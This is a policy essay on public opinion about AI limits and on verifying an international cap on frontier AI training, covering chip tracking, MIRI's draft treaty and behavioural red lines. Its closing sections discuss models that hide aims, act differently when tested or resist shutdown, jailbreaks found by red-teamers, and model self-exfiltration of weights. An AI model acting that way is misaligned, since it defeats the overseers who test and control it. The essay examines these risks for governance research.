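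People who thought more of their compatriots would contribute were also more willing to contribute themselves. This is consistent with doubt about others making people less willing to contribute, but it doesn't prove it, because people also tend to assume that others are like them. The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Nobody had to pay anything, so some people probably exaggerated their own generosity, and their lower guesses about others may have been closer to the truth.

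An error of that size could determine whether a power races in the game described earlier. With an expected loss of 2, a power races if it thinks there is a 43% chance that its rival will hold back, but holds back if it thinks the chance is 69%.

However, the climate finding is about ordinary people in the respondent's own country. A limit on frontier AI depends on a few governments and companies whose positions are largely public. Someone who doubts that Trump will sign a treaty has not misjudged him, because he has repeatedly rejected international control. Making the public more hopeful would not change his position.

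The finding applies better to what voters and legislators believe about other voters. In an AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, so a Republican senator who assumes they are relaxed about it would be wrong. But nobody seems to have measured whether politicians or voters underestimate support for AI limits, as Andre and colleagues did for climate action. The wording effects would also make this difficult to measure, since a senator's guess that 40% of voters want a pause would be too low by the Future of Life Institute's figure and far too high by the CBS one.

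Some evidence also suggests that doubt does not destroy support. Bryson Gillette scored survey respondents on how well they knew what AI could already do. 77% of high scorers expected superhuman AI to be built, compared with 54% of low scorers, yet high scorers were also more likely to support strong regulation. So people can still support a limit they expect to fail. Bryson Gillette did not ask whether respondents would give money, call a legislator or change their vote over the issue, and doubt would probably discourage such actions more than it weakens support.

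### Why a majority may not be enough

Few Americans choose a candidate because of AI. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% of voters named it the country's most important issue and another 2% named it second. Suppose only those 4%, or 40 of every 1,000 voters, might vote on AI, and that 30 of them want limits and 10 do not. If one in five on each side would switch candidates over it, a politician who supports limits gains six votes and loses two. That net gain of four votes, or 0.4% of the electorate, would matter only in a very close race.

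By contrast, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Both figures can be true, because most people would like their candidate to favour guardrails but would not leave a candidate they agree with on the economy to get them. A company whose business depends on the outcome cares much more than the average voter, and the industry's campaign groups raised over $100 million.

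An issue can still influence politics when few people rank it highly. In the same Puck survey, only 2% named abortion among their top two issues and 2% named gun rights, yet both have shaped American politics for decades. Organised minorities vote on those issues, donate, and punish politicians who defy them. Supporters of AI limits could have a similar influence without AI becoming most people's main concern. AI may also have become more prominent since July, and 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected it to become a more important political issue. But it seems to have decided few votes in the November midterms.

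Voters also have trouble knowing which party to reward. AP-NORC found that people trusted the two parties almost equally on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll that month gave Republicans a small advantage. Quinnipiac, however, found independents siding with the Democrats. A party has less reason to take a political risk for a limit if voters do not yet associate that party with the cause.

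Politicians can also respond to public worry about AI without supporting any red line. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between its two surveys, while support for regulation changed much less. In AP-NORC's poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. A legislator could satisfy many worried voters by voting to block a data centre and fund retraining, without restricting self-improvement or self-replication.

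Trump has kept his position on AI despite its unpopularity, and he cannot run for president again. In September, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) listed AI with tariffs and the Iran war among the issues on which he was at odds with voters. Two-thirds of the Senate would also have to approve a binding treaty, so Democrats would probably need Republican votes even with their new majority. Most Republican voters say AI is moving too fast, but in the CBS poll only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

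## Whether an AI limit could be checked

Before approving a binding treaty on AI, US senators would want to know whether the US could catch China cheating. At present it probably could not. Researchers who study verification think a few years of serious work could make it possible to check compliance with a cap on large training runs, but they are much less confident that compliance with rules on how AI systems behave could be checked.

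Much of the detailed work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways for the US and China to check limits on each other's AI. They assumed worldwide political will like that in the US after the attacks of September 2001, and that a government might spend billions of dollars trying to cheat.

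### Following the chips

A cap on training runs would limit the number of calculations a developer can use to make a model. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking the specialised chips that do the calculations, since chips are harder to copy or hide than software.

To check a limit on AI, inspectors would start by counting AI chips. Each country would declare who owns its chips and where they are. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. The millions already in use would be harder to find because nobody has kept a central record of them.

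Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, check the identity of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. Scher and Thiergart would also have intelligence agencies look for undeclared data centres, but would not rely on this because it may work only for sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

Inspectors could ignore sites that are too small to matter. But developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so even a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring.

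The hardest step is confirming what the remaining chips are doing, because training a model and running a finished one both consist of basic arithmetic. But large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a few dozen to a few hundred can answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore divide chips into groups of about 128 and restrict the flow of data between groups. The chips could still run existing models but could not efficiently train a large one together. Another method is to have the operator record its work, then repeat small parts of it in a data centre both sides trust and check whether the results match.

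Finally, inspectors would add up the work they had confirmed and compare it with what the chips could have done. Suppose the cap is 10^24 calculations and a data centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, running at half their maximum speed. A forbidden run would take about 560,000 chip-hours. The data centre has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of them to rule out a violation, and more than 99% over a year. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 calculations might really involve 1.5 × 10^25, which is enough of a difference to hide five forbidden runs. Restricting the flow of data avoids this problem, because inspectors need to show only that the chips could not have worked together.

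| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Restricting data flow between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything entering and leaving a site | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their own location | High | 2–4 years |
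| Adding up confirmed chip use | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Repeating parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitors in or beside chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

These are Scher and Thiergart's own rough estimates. Most of the quick methods require foreign inspectors inside data centres, and the methods that could replace inspectors need years of development. "Under 1 year" therefore means that the US and China could be checking each other by the end of 2027 if both governments were already willing to let inspectors in.

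### Second opinions

Other researchers reached similar conclusions without calling for a halt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a study led by RAND researchers, describes six ways to catch a violation: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure signs such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the devices, and a determined state could probably evade them until the technology improves.

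The three methods that depend on people could start soonest. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were independent, together they would have a 66% chance of exposing it, well above the 25% and 40% needed in the worked examples of treaty enforcement. But the chances would probably not be independent, because a government that can silence whistleblowers can also tell its staff what to say in interviews.

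In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited verification even then. They write that states could already verify many AI agreements, but these are mainly agreements to share knowledge or pool resources, which would not limit anyone's AI.

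The forecast for data centres deserves some weight because it rests on pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. The proposed solution would require installing special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust.

However, the three studies are not fully independent. Scher was one of more than 20 people who wrote the Oxford study, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worked on both that study and RAND's. A better test would be a trial in a working data centre, with experts paid to try to cheat. The subject is attracting more attention. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could give the two countries more scope to cooperate on shared risks.

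### A treaty on paper

In November 2025 MIRI published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The US and China would lead a coalition that would try to include every country. The two would form an executive council, which could later admit others, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the treaty from day to day.

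| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approved methods only; US and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree in writing |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 to train an existing model further | Prohibited |

These thresholds are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the draft would allow, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released the same year, took about five times as many. The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is ten times as high as the draft's, and it triggers safety duties rather than a ban. Under the draft, people could still use such models, and the technical body could make exceptions for safe activities such as developing medical technology and self-driving cars.

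The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. At half speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10^24 calculations, so a small company with one such cluster would pose little danger. But 100 of these clusters working together could reach the limit in about two weeks.

A limit on computing power would not be enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10^22 calculations, which would not need approval, could produce a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 today. The draft would therefore ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder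 to verify. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments would check the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not willing to accept all this. They propose starting with measures to build confidence and transparency, then adding restrictions as support grows. The incident channel that the US and China announced in September 2026 would fit the early stages, but it is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors approve an American training run.

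If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" its work, which might include cyberattacks or military force. The threat of such measures could deter a small country, but the US and China could hardly use force against each other without risking a war worse than many of the violations.

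The executive council would also have to approve any challenge inspection, and it could act only by consensus. On a plain reading, the US or China could block an inspection of itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Each country could also use its own intelligence agencies, but inspectors would be most useful when those agencies had found something suspicious without proving a violation.

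### Missing chips

The 16-chip limit is about 3,000 times smaller than the sites that Scher and Thiergart think a search might find, so the draft depends on counting nearly all the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) shows that no one is close to doing this. The research group Epoch AI estimated there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips and identified the facilities housing 15% of them. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, leaving 4.5 million untraced. But Epoch AI relied on public information, and inspectors with legal powers should do much better.

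They would have to do far better to enforce a cap of 10^24. The figures below assume that a single cheater has all the missing chips, that each chip is as fast as an H100, and that the chips run together at half speed.

| Chips missing from the count | Time to reach 10^24 calculations | Time to reach 10^27 calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (202,000) | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 0.1% (20,200) | 28 hours | 3 years |
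| 0.01% (2,020) | 12 days | 32 years |

Inspectors could find 99.99% of the world's chips and still miss enough for a forbidden run. But a single run slightly over the cap would probably not be a disaster, since developers have already trained larger models. A run a thousand times larger would be much more worrying, and a cheating developer would need far more chips to finish it in a reasonable time. A strict cap therefore gives inspectors a margin for error, as long as the computation needed to make a dangerous model does not fall too quickly.

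New training methods could also make small sites more dangerous. A developer could divide a run among many permitted clusters, or among several cloud companies, so that no part is large enough to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that developers can now distribute large-scale training with about a hundredth of the data flow between chips. If so, restricting data flow between groups of chips, one of the most promising quick methods, may soon stop working unless the restrictions are tight enough to interfere with ordinary use. The same paper warns that large training runs could become undetectable within a decade. According to the paper, the strongest sceptic is Mueller, who thinks governing AI chips would require unrealistic control over all distributed computing.

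*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests several responses:

- limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters;
- lowering the size at which monitoring starts;
- having internet providers look for suspicious transfers of data;
- telling intelligence agencies to search for distributed training.

A competent cheat might disguise the transfers, and a lower limit would require more intrusive inspections. These measures could keep a limit useful for some years, but probably not for the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last.

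### Secrets, research and power

Inspectors checking a data centre could learn military or commercial secrets, an example of the transparency–security trade-off. Some methods reveal much more than others. Cameras and restrictions on data flow would show inspectors where chips are and how they are connected, but not what software they run. Repeating a training run requires the software itself, although a trusted data centre could in principle repeat the run and report only whether the results matched. Both sides would have to believe that nobody had built a secret way into that data centre.

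MIRI's draft treaty would require more than MIRI's own survey suggests is necessary at first. A developer planning a training run of more than 10^22 calculations would have to give the treaty's staff supervised access to all its training code and data. China has objected to outsiders seeing confidential models and training processes, and American companies would surely object too. A treaty that banned only the largest runs, and checked for them through restrictions on data flow, would be easier for both countries to accept, but its staff would have to work without that code and data.

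Scher and colleagues call limits on research "normally a bad idea" but defend them as unavoidable. Governments already restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and the draft would still allow specialised AI. But researchers have openly published most of the basic ideas behind modern AI, and a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train could do the same for a general one. Officials would have to decide what scientists may study and publish, and in the US, opponents might well challenge a publication ban in court as a violation of free speech. But without the research ban, a cap on calculations would lose much of its effect within a few years. Governments that found the ban unacceptable could still use a cap to gain time, but it would be unlikely to prevent superintelligence indefinitely.

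An authority that tracks chips, monitors training and interviews researchers could also abuse its power. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because private companies could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good argument if superintelligence is coming soon and someone can control it. Otherwise, the treaty would risk real abuses of power to prevent a hypothetical danger. The draft treaty also gives the US and China much more say than other countries, which could take part in debates when invited and would lose access to AI chips if they refused to join.

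Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action and monitoring only large-scale computing, which would protect most ordinary users from surveillance. But their study covers the use of thousands of chips for months, while 2,020 H100s could break MIRI's cap in 12 days. Monitoring limited to the scale they studied may therefore be too narrow to verify compliance with MIRI's draft.

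### Keys and exits

Some researchers have proposed giving each party a key to the others' AI infrastructure. One way would be to build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. If every party had to approve each licence, any one of them could halt another's AI development by refusing.

This would partly make up for the lack of an outside enforcer, because a country that cheated would lose its computing power without anyone having to impose sanctions. But a government could also withhold its key during a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. Requiring several parties to agree to a shutdown would reduce that risk, but in a treaty between two powers it would let the cheating country block its own shutdown. The chips would also have to withstand the best hackers of the countries that owned them.

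In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) hopes for something like this but does not count on it, and assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The paper is mainly about when a cap on training should end. None of the major treaties it studies, including those on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer, contains a condition for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. A cap on AI needs such a condition more, because each year of restraint could also delay medical or economic benefits.

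It is hard to find a condition for lifting the cap that is both meaningful and easy to check. A fixed period is easy to check, but AI may be no safer when it ends. A period without AI accidents would be some evidence of safety, but only for the weaker systems that the treaty allowed, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research would be the most relevant condition, but companies eager to resume would aim to satisfy its wording whether or not their systems were safe.

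Finke therefore recommends starting with a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The parties would have to agree to these conditions. If they didn't, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. This might attract governments that would never sign an indefinite halt, but it would strengthen the position of whichever one most wanted to resume, since that government could reject every proposed condition and wait. MIRI's draft has the opposite weakness, because it could keep restrictions in place for decades while experts disagreed about whether AI was safe.

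A party could also leave Finke's treaty on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Members would then have time to respond if an outsider was about to catch up. But if the US or China left, the other would also have only four months to prepare, less than the six months' notice required by the landmine treaty. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

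### Why behaviour is harder to check

A cap on training can be checked by looking at chips, but many of the Global Call's sample red lines concern what an AI system does or might do. In December 2025 The Future Society, which had helped launch the Call, brought 76 experts from 16 countries together in London to discuss how to define and enforce such lines. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes the difficulties frankly.

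| Red line | Why compliance is hard to check |
|---|---|
| No mass manipulation | People disagree about what counts as manipulation, and its effects can be delayed |
| No uncontrolled self-improvement | AI already helps to improve AI, so any threshold looks arbitrary |
| No hidden aims or resistance to shutdown | A model may behave well in tests and differently afterwards |
| No killing without meaningful human control | A person may approve the machine's choices without examining them |
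| No help with weapons of mass destruction | Whether advice is useful depends on what the user already knows |

The last example comes from *AI Red Lines*, an essay on the World Economic Forum's website. The essay calls for lines that are clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. A ban on helping with such weapons is obviously justified but not clear, because a chemistry lesson that is harmless to most students might give a terrorist the one step he was missing.

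Even a clear limit would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to show that a system will not do something in situations they have not tested. In an example from Finke, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past one system's safeguards against harmful answers, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The system was not known to be hiding anything, and a model that recognised a test and changed its behaviour would be harder still to assess.

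Inspectors would also need to know that the model they tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart think secure hardware could nearly solve this problem in theory, but they are more doubtful about the tests themselves. Governments could refuse access for national security reasons, and companies could refuse it to protect trade secrets.

Many of the experts in London thought red lines could become "purely symbolic" without technical means of verification. They generally thought it more practical to put limits into procurement rules, regulations for particular industries and existing agreements than to wait for a new treaty. Independent tests before release had strong support. Such tests could catch careless developers and obvious faults, even if they could not prove that a system would never cross a line.

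A cap on training avoids these problems by measuring the number of calculations that go into a model. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could confirm this number without learning whether the limit had made anyone safer. A cap could forbid a large but harmless model and allow a small but dangerous one. Finke thinks governments could in principle restrict dangerous abilities directly, but notes that no current definition of those abilities would withstand attempts to get around it. Finke therefore sees more promise in combining limits that are easier to verify with conditions for relaxing them.

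The ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission may be the easiest behavioural red line to check. A model has to send its weights out of a data centre to copy itself elsewhere, and inspectors could restrict and monitor outgoing data. This could make an escape attempt harder to complete and easier to notice, though it would not show whether the model would try. The method would work only while the weights stayed in monitored data centres, so it would not cover models that developers had already released for anyone to download.
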